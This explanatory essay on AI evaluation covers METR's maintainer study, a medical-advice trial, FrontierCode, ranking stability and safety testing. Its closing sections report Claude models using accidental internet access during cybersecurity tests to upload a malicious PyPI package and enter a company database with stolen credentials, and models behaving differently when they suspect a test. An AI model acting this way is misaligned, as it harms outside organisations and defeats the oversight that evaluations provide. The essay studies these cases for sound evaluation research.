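In March 2026, METR published a study that changed one of these conditions, what counts as success. On SWE-bench Verified, a fix succeeds if it passes the hidden tests. In a real open-source project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) reads the change and decides whether to merge it.

METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. The main analysis covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who had written each change. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

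Most of the changes the maintainers reviewed had passed the tests. METR counted any change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. This could understate the agents' performance, since some SWE-bench tests fail correct fixes. But when the maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 tasks, they found a valid fix for only one.

Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes they accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

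After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjusted gap of 24 points is less certain than its standard error suggests, because METR's calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. The baseline rate of 68% comes from 47 changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. The adjusted gap would still be substantial across that range, at about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%.

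It also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest may have stricter standards or just a stricter reviewer.

The maintainers turned down some changes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke something else or did not solve the original problem. GPT-5 had considerably more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models. Adjusted scores were still roughly half the automated test scores even when METR loosened the standard and counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

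METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The study therefore measures how often an agent's first draft is good enough, and a team that expects to send drafts back could get much more usable work from the same model.

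Other details of the setup could have biased the result in either direction. The maintainers had none of the automatic checks they normally use. They ignored missing tests, which favored the agents, because maintainers usually expect a change to include tests. They might have recognized some of the human changes, which had been part of their projects for years. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide.

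METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. Adjusted acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so this could be chance. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore good evidence that the benchmark overstated how much of the agents' unrevised work maintainers would merge, but weak evidence about whether the gap was growing.

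### Medical advice in ordinary hands

In METR's study, the agents got the same task descriptions as on the benchmark. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues also changed who asks and what they say. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks. The team ran a randomized trial with 1,298 participants from the United Kingdom. They registered the design and analysis plan for the human experiment in advance.

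Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They all agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action, and named the medical conditions that led them to it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

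| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group compared with people using a model | better | no significant difference |

For the results in the first row, the researchers gave the models the full scenario and the same questions, without a person in between. They added this part after registering the study.

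The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people who used a model. If a third of the model users' answers contained one, for example, about 47% of the control group's would. The model users did significantly worse on this outcome, so the paper's abstract is too mild in describing them as "no better than the control group".

The transcripts suggest that the models lost their advantage partly because participants gave them incomplete information. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate when given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

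Much of the correct advice in the chats never reached the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right, and participants were not much better at picking out the right ones. The models could also be inconsistent. When two participants sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

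The drop from 94.9% for models alone to under 34.5% for people using them probably exaggerates the loss. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition, which favors longer lists, and participants named 1.33 conditions on average. The results for course of action don't have this problem, because each answer was exactly one of five options. On that measure, models alone still beat people using them by at least 12 points on average, though the gap for Llama 3 was small enough to be due to chance.

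Bean and colleagues then checked whether two tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 of its questions about the conditions in the scenarios and compared the models' accuracy on them with how well people did using the same models. The two measures were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding answer right.

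The second was a simulation in which another language model played the patient. It had much more ecological validity than an exam, since the simulated patient described symptoms in a conversation and then answered the same questions as the human participants. But the simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3%. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten answers about course of action were either all right or all wrong.

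The simulation only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. If it had predicted human accuracy perfectly, a ten-point difference between scenarios in the simulation would have meant a ten-point difference among people. For choosing a course of action, the actual difference was two to three points, and the estimate was clearly above zero only for GPT-4o. For naming conditions, the simulation's results had no relationship to people's.

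The trial is itself a test with limited ecological validity. Participants received £2.25 to imagine having symptoms, while a real patient can check whether a headache is getting worse and has more reason to pay attention. Fear might make a real patient more or less careful. The ten scenarios were mostly about common conditions and can't represent everything people ask a chatbot about their health.

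Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so neither study gives a reliable estimate for models from late 2026. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms or follow a project's conventions much more often, but higher scores on MedQA or SWE-bench would not show whether it does.

### Grading what a maintainer would merge

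Benchmark makers can respond by making their tests more like actual use. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite METR's findings as one reason for creating the coding benchmark that Cognition released in June 2026. They asked more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks from projects they maintain and to define what counts as an acceptable change. Each task took a developer more than 40 hours.

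Some of the resulting criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet for the maintainer to merge it. Others give credit for qualities such as readability. Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and a language model judges less tangible qualities. If an agent writes its own tests, they must fail on the original, faulty code, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault.

In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was the same, so the code would have passed a test of behavior. But if someone later changed where warnings go, the first line would be separated from the rest, so the maintainer had made this a blocker.

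Cognition extended the approach in October with FrontierCode 2.0, which uses 55% more repositories. It also has more blockers, including some for requirements that the task descriptions leave unstated, as real requests do, and that the agent should work out for itself. For example, if a task describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, a thorough agent should fix both.

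| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) raised the top score to 49.1%, for Fable 5.2.

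The share of changes that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as these percentages and may be a good deal higher. A change that misses any blocker scores zero, and one that meets them all gets partial or full credit depending on the other criteria. If an agent met all the blockers on 60% of tasks and earned 75% of the credit on those, its score would be 45%, even though 60% of its changes were mergeable.

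The standard may also be stricter than the one real maintainers apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project actually merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found overlooked edge cases in solutions taken from the projects. Some merged human changes might therefore fail the benchmark. METR's human baseline would also help in judging agents' scores against this standard. If only 70% of the original human changes met all the blockers, an agent at 60% would be close to normal practice.

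Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells coding agents and makes SWE-2. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's score of 50.0% on version 1.1, which was within a point of a much more expensive competitor's. Cognition still published version 2.0, although SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared on both versions. But SWE-2 led Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from, by about six points on both versions, so the gains from Cognition's training were apparently not limited to the older tasks.

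Outsiders can't check much of this, since Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Epoch AI labels version 1.1 "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page. FrontierCode resembles a maintainer's review more closely than SWE-bench does, but the simulated patients also resembled real ones more closely than an exam does. Researchers could test FrontierCode directly by showing maintainers a new set of AI-written changes without the scores and seeing whether they merge the ones that met the criteria.

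### When scores did predict

METR's study also contains some of the better evidence that test results predict acceptance. The averages above imply that maintainers accepted about 39% of the changes that passed the tests, or 58% after adjusting for the human baseline. Maintainers also looked at some changes that failed, and found an acceptable one for only one task in 27. The comparison is rough because those failed changes were not a random sample, but failing the tests was a strong sign that a change wasn't ready, while passing was much weaker evidence that it was.

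Test scores also gave some indication of which models did better by maintainers' judgments. METR estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the longest horizon by both standards, about 50 minutes based on the automated tests and eight minutes based on maintainers' judgments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model, had the shortest horizon by both standards, but GPT-5 tied with it at two minutes based on maintainers' judgments. GPT-5 had ranked second on the tests, at 39 minutes. These estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks take people a similar amount of time.

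It is hard to say how often benchmarks predict performance in use, because failures attract more attention. Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 examples from education, healthcare, software and law in which good test results did not lead to useful systems. In one, a widely used hospital model missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong results in its developer's own validation. Mondal and Bhardwaj conclude that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic. Their examples show that it can occur in different fields and for different reasons, but not how common it is, because all of them are failures. Measuring that would require choosing a set of systems before knowing how they turned out, recording their test scores, and counting the successes as well.

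### Why field data can mislead too

The firm might ignore benchmarks and judge assistants by their records in use. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn that such records often measure something different from what people want to know. Their main example is driverless cars.

California required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when automated driving stopped and a person took over. These reports don't reliably show which company's cars are better, because a company that tests on quiet suburban roads may have fewer disengagements than one that tests in a city center, even if its cars are worse. The reports also left out simulations, private roads and driving in other states. California's motor vehicle department says that the reports describe each company's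 own activity and are not meant for comparing companies. The state has since changed its reporting rules, which also makes it difficult to compare results over time.

National crash reports have other gaps. Companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, early reports may be incomplete, and several reports may describe the same event. The counts also aren't adjusted for exposure, such as miles driven, so a company whose cars drive ten times as far will probably have more crashes even if they crash less often per mile.

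The firm could face the same problem. Suppose assistant A draws 300 complaints from 10,000 requests in a month, and assistant B draws 200 from 4,000. B has fewer complaints but a higher complaint rate, 5% compared with A's 3%. B might still be the better assistant if it also received most of the billing disputes. And if A's chat window hides the complaint button, neither rate is a good guide to what customers experienced.

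Exposure data solve part of the problem. Lin and colleagues discuss a study that compared the crash rate of Waymo's robotaxis over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Such a comparison still has to match the cars and the human drivers on location, road type and driving conditions. Severe crashes are so rare that detecting a difference in their rate can take hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo also had a stake in the conclusion, but only Waymo had the detailed mileage records that made the study possible. Lin and colleagues don't think this disqualifies such studies, but they ask operators to be open about their data and methods and, where possible, to let others repeat the analysis.

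They also recommend deciding what a comparison will need before the system goes into use, because nobody can recover exposure data that a company never recorded. The firm could draw 200 finished conversations at random each month and have staff judge whether the assistant solved the problem. If it solved about 80%, the margin of error would be roughly 5.5 points. Complaints and hidden buttons would no longer affect the result, but it would depend on the staff's standards, which can vary. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected almost a third of the human-written code their projects had already merged. The firm might also want to choose reviewers whose jobs don't depend on how well the assistant does.

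## Whether rankings can be trusted when levels cannot

The firm now has many reasons to doubt that its assistant will get 91% of requests right. But it may still be able to trust the benchmark to show that this assistant is better than the rival that scored 86.0%. Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, defends benchmarks on these grounds, including benchmarks that don't represent any real use.

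### Hardt's case for rankings

Hardt grants most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks. The abstract of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* lists gaming, overfitting, misleading comparisons between people and machines, and poor transfer to the real world. Hardt's article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives a similar list and adds, "All of this is true." Hardt wants to explain why the field made so much progress anyway.

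Researchers try many model designs, score them on the same benchmark, keep the ones that score higher, and build on those. This requires only that the scores put the designs in the right order. Accuracy varies a lot between datasets, even similar ones, but according to Hardt, the order mostly stays the same. A design that wins on one large dataset will therefore probably win on others, so researchers can make real progress on an unrepresentative test. Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than evaluations of individual models, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

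The reasoning is sound if order really does survive a change of data, and researchers have tested that most thoroughly on ImageNet.

### Replacing ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and from about the same period as the originals. Online workers checked the labels using the original instructions.

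Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both tests, and the original leader dropped to third without any meaningful difference in accuracy from the new leader. A straight line describes the results well:

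new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model with 80% on the old test would get about 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 70% would get about 57.5%, so a ten-point lead grows to about eleven. This is evidence against a common explanation for the drop, that years of tuning had taught models the quirks of the old test images. If that were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, they got almost exactly the original accuracies.

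This replication kept the classes, the source and the trained models the same. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) changed all three. Its dataset matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but was designed to be as different as possible otherwise. The classes are unrelated nouns that ImageNet doesn't include, and software picked the images from the web by their captions. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong.

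Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known designs from scratch on this dataset. To avoid tuning until they got the order they expected, they set the same tuning budget for every design in advance. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. AlexNet's accuracy was about 40%, compared with 57% on ImageNet, and the best design, EfficientNet V2, reached about 60%, compared with 85%. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, although its lead shrank from 28 percentage points to about 20.

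A dataset full of wrong labels can still rank models correctly. Suppose a random 10% of the firm's answer keys are faulty and cause every correct reply to be marked wrong. The two assistants' scores fall from 90.8% and 86.0% to 81.7% and 77.4%, and the better one still leads. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a related theoretical result. If labelers are unreliable, the best way to compare models is to collect one label per item, rather than several to check each other. However, faulty keys that favor one model can reverse the order.

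The nine designs in the ImageNot experiment were milestones from a decade of research, and large differences are easier to reproduce than small ones. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the designs on CIFAR-10, most of the best ones were within each other's margins of error.

Other studies also found that ImageNet rankings were less reliable in some cases. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) looked at practical image collections such as camera-trap photographs and eye scans. For four of them, a model's average accuracy on the other practical collections predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models with more careful labels. Gains on the old labels matched gains on the new ones closely among the weaker half of the models, but less closely among the stronger half. Judged by the new labels, several models'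 predictions were more accurate than the old labels, so the old test sometimes marked correct answers as wrong.

### Unequal preparation

Hardt doesn't claim that rankings of language models are as stable as ImageNet rankings were. In the ImageNet era, researchers trained competing designs on the same data. Developers now train language models on different and often secret data, so one model's training data may include many more tasks like those in the test. Hardt compares this to an exam for which a worse student prepared better.

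Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to even out the preparation. They took 61 models and 24 benchmarks that come with training examples. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they trained it on that benchmark's own examples, which meant making 1,464 specialized models. They then measured how well each pair of benchmarks agreed, using Kendall's tau:

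tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Without the extra training, tau averaged 0.51. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks disagreed about which of two models was better roughly a quarter of the time. With the training, tau rose to 0.74, which means they disagreed about 13% of the time. Agreement improved for 95% of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.56 to 0.82.

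This is good evidence that much of the original disagreement came from unequal preparation. But all the models had fewer than 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. The researchers left out six benchmarks because of problems during training, such as a failure to improve more than a fifth of the models, and this may have made the agreement look better. Some companies don't let outsiders train their models in this way.

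Another limitation is that the method shows which model does best after all the models have had the same practice, while the firm may want to use a model as it comes. If one developer's training has made its model better at real customer requests, the firm should count that in the model's favor. Zhang and colleagues reply that practitioners usually specialize a model for their own application anyway. The method should work well for firms that do this.

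Hardt sees another source of instability in leaderboards that combine many tasks, where adding new models can change the order of those already listed. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tests. Model A beats model B on two tests and loses to it on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models enter. Both finish below A and B on the two tests A won, but between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead.

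### The common factor behind capability scores

Models that do well on competition mathematics usually do well on coding too. Statisticians can describe this pattern with a common factor, a single number for each model that accounts for much of the variation in scores across all the tests. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the main factor accounted for 69% of the variation before the extra training and 85% afterward. Models whose initial training used more computing scored higher on this factor. It is still unclear whether the factor measures general ability, size, or something else that tends to come with both.

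If most of the difference between models comes from one common factor, many different tests will put them in roughly the same order. This would help explain why unrepresentative benchmarks can rank models well. A strong common factor also fits the finding by Desai and colleagues that capability benchmarks agree even when they have different labels. Safety benchmarks agree much less, so the explanation doesn't extend to them.

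In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested how far patterns in existing scores can replace further testing. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible combinations had a score. On benchmarks the models had in common, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in scores. Their program, BenchPress, represents each model by two numbers and each benchmark by two weights, and uses these to estimate missing scores.

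To check the estimates, the researchers hid some known scores and had BenchPress predict them. Half the predictions were within 4.6 points. With results from five well-chosen benchmarks, including the science test GPQA-Diamond and the programming contest site Codeforces, half were within 3.93 points. BenchPress also predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using five scores from each model and otherwise only data from before that model's release. Half of those predictions were within 4.83 points. This test is more convincing because it would have been harder to pick the five benchmarks to suit models that didn't exist yet.

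Errors of this size still allow a rough estimate of where a model stands, but the firm's two candidates are only 4.8 points apart. BenchPress ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly with a five-point margin, which excludes many of the close comparisons that buyers care about. The data also mix developers' own scores with independent ones. BenchPress predicts only benchmark scores, so its success doesn't show that the common factor predicts how well a model serves customers.

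### When the order changes

A striking failure occurred in a competition for AI agents that diagnose faults and plan maintenance for industrial equipment such as chillers. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares teams' scores on 11 public scenarios with their scores on 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar types of equipment. Every team used the same language model. Teams improved the agent's planning in one track and its execution of plans in the other.

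| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The planning results resemble ImageNet's, with lower scores and a fairly similar order. In execution, the average score barely changed, but public rank did not predict hidden rank. The public leader fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams that had scored 45.5% rose to 63.6%.

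Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance" is too strong. With 11 scenarios, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 15 points, so the leader's fall from eight successes to five could easily be luck. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, puts the 95% interval for the correlation at about −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result only suggestive. It also cites Recht and colleagues as evidence that rankings break down when data change, but they found nearly the opposite. The paper proposes that benchmark makers test directly whether rankings transfer, for example by ranking agents on chillers and then checking whether the order holds on hydraulic pumps.

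The competition's overall winner also depended on how the organizers combined the scores. They gave public results twice the weight of hidden ones, and the team whose execution score had dropped so far won by 0.23 points. Patel and colleagues recalculated the ranking with 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

The choice of tasks can matter just as much. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 models on every possible selection of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. The 70 selections produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed about the top three. Many of the models were variants of the same basic design, so their scores were likely to be close. In the ImageNot experiment, by contrast, the best and worst designs were 28 points apart. Rankings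 seem to stay the same on new data when the gaps between models are large, and to become unreliable when the gaps are small compared with the noise in the test.

Easy tests make this worse by removing the gaps between models' scores. On the leaderboard of SvelteBench, a coding benchmark for the web framework Svelte, 39 models share first place with 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scores 98.9% and ranks below the budget model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. That result is not a good reason to choose Flash-Lite over Astra for difficult work.

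Targeted training is harder to guard against, because it can create a large gap that has little to do with ability. Koyejo points out that Recht and colleagues tested what happens when images get harder, not what happens when some developers train for a test more than others. Cognition's two versions of FrontierCode give a small example with current models. Of the six models compared earlier, Cognition's own SWE-2 fell behind two models it had beaten on the old version, while the other five kept their order. SWE-2 may have been better prepared for the old version, or had more trouble with the new unstated requirements.

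### The better assistant may still lose money

Suppose the order is right and the firm's first candidate, A, really is better than its rival, B. The firm wants to let the assistant settle requests without review. Each correct answer saves £4 of staff time, and each wrong one costs £30 in mistaken refunds and complaints. The firm breaks even at an accuracy of 30/34, or about 88.2%. With 10,000 requests a month, the results would be:

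| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 90.8% | 86.0% |
| Monthly result if the score holds in use | £8,720 gain | £7,600 loss |
| Accuracy in use if both fall ten points | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| Monthly result at that accuracy | £25,280 loss | £41,600 loss |

A is better in both cases, but in the second the firm should use neither. The firm can't learn this from a ranking of A and B, however stable, because the ranking leaves out the option of having staff do the work. The firm could add that option by giving its staff the same 1,000 requests. But people and AI systems find different things difficult, so there is less reason to expect their order to hold when conditions change.

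Koyejo connects the issue to Michael Scriven's 1967 distinction between formative evaluation, which helps people improve something they are still developing, and summative evaluation, which judges whether the finished thing works. A developer who follows a wrong ranking may waste a training run, but usually discovers the mistake and is the one harmed by it. If a company releases an inadequate system because it ranked first, much of the harm falls on its customers.

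Rankings are therefore good evidence for choosing between research designs, or for deciding which three of twenty models to try first. The evidence is stronger if the gaps are well outside the margin of error, several different tests agree, and no developer has had much more practice on them than the others. A ranking can also support an upgrade. If the firm's current assistant performs acceptably and a new model clearly beats it on tests like these, the new one will probably be acceptable too, though the firm should check that it isn't worse on billing disputes. A ranking isn't enough for deciding how many staff to keep or whether to let an assistant issue refunds, because those decisions require an estimate of how often the assistant will be wrong. Deciding whether to pay more for the better model also requires such an estimate, because the value of its lead depends on how large that lead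 will be in use.

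## Why safety claims ask more of a test

A tester needs only a few clear successes to show that a model can do something, but to show that it is safe enough, they have to establish that certain failures are rare across everything that might happen in use. The firm's 908 right answers are good evidence that its assistant can handle customer requests, but very weak evidence that it will almost never tell one customer another customer's home address.

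### How many clean trials a rare harm needs

Suppose the firm tests for this directly. It draws 1,000 requests at random from its log, and the assistant discloses no addresses. If the true rate of disclosure is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

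For 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%. The true rate may be zero, but the firm can't rule out 30 disclosures a month among its 10,000 requests, and a company with a million uses can't rule out 3,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one trial fails.

The calculation also assumes that the trials represent real use and that the firm notices every failure. If the 1,000 trials are 100 requests repeated ten times each, and the assistant handles each request the same way every time, the bound is about 3%. If the person checking the answers spots only half the disclosures, the bound doubles. Reweighting the results can't correct for kinds of request that are missing from the test.

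Small errors matter much less in capability scores than in safety scores. If the assistant's accuracy is one point lower than the firm thinks, the firm's staff get another 100 requests a month, while if its disclosure rate is one point higher, the assistant gives another 100 people's addresses to strangers each month.

### Cases missing from the sample

The firm's log records how its customers behave, but not what a fraudster would do after discovering that the assistant gives out addresses. Attackers choose their requests, so a failure that is rare in the log can become common once somebody finds and shares it. They can also keep trying, and a trick that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

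Published success rates for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, depend heavily on conditions that *EvalSafetyGap* lists: the assumed attacker, the number of attempts, the judge and the defenses in place. A jailbreak rate therefore describes a model facing a particular kind of attacker, and a developer can't sample the attackers the model will face next year.

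Some dangerous situations involve no attacker. In 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

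Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no sign of misbehavior this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. A very low average failure rate can hide a situation in which failure is this common, and it does not protect the people who encounter that situation.

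More trials of the same kind would not have helped, and they take a long time to run. The runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so three million of them would take at least 30 million hours.

### What six common benchmarks cover

Regulators have tried to list what developers should look for. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act names four systemic risks, including loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. It also lists capabilities and propensities (behavioral tendencies) that may contribute to such risks.

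Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared this list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. They chose five (MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and BBQ) from those that five large developers reported using, leaving out coding and mathematics tests, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which of 13 capabilities and nine propensities each question tested.

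| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | about 105,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | about 56,000 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

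To check the labels, experts classified 597 of the questions. Their agreement with Gemini, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. This does little to confirm the zeros, because the sample came from the same six benchmarks and probably contained no questions about evading oversight that Gemini could have missed. But the zeros are plausible, since nobody would expect a school or professional exam to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

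MMLU inflates the large total. It supplies 115,700 of the questions, although its own exam has only about 16,000. The rest appear to be practice questions from other tests that come with the download. The small numbers also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported biosecurity tests from SecureBio, but the study did not include these tests in its six benchmarks, so the 17 questions understate what those developers test.

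The study shows that a developer can't use high scores on these six benchmarks to argue that its model is unable to evade oversight. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, repeats the zeros as a finding about "the entire public benchmark corpus", but Prandi and colleagues don't claim that. They acknowledge that other safety benchmarks exist and that companies commission specialized, often confidential, tests from groups such as METR. Evidence on whether a model can evade oversight has to come from outside these six benchmarks, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes that evidence as scattered and unevenly evaluated.

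### A failed attempt to find an ability

Suppose a developer tests a dangerous ability by asking a model to break into a practice computer 100 times, and the model never succeeds. By the earlier formula, its success rate is below about 3%, but that limit applies only to the instructions, tools and time limits used in the test. Somebody with better software or more patience might succeed with the same model. If its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, they could also train it further.

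Test methods affect results even when nobody is trying to hide or reveal anything. The scores Epoch AI measured on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly when it improved its test setup. Refusals can also hide an ability. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined two thirds of the questions about dangerous knowledge. Testers often try to prevent such refusals. The models in Anthropic's four incidents ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard for such tests.

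If a firm tests its assistant halfheartedly, it errs on the side of caution: it may underestimate the assistant and keep more staff than it needs. When the ability being tested is dangerous, the same mistake makes the model look safer than it is. Testers can reduce this risk by adding time, attempts and better tools until the success rate stops rising. Even then, the model may be able to do more with methods they haven't tried.

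### Models that suspect a test

A model that can cause harm may still never do so. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers it much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity than to find out what it can do. One reason is that the model may behave differently in a test than in real use.

In 43% of automated behavior audits, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether this awareness makes the model look better or worse.

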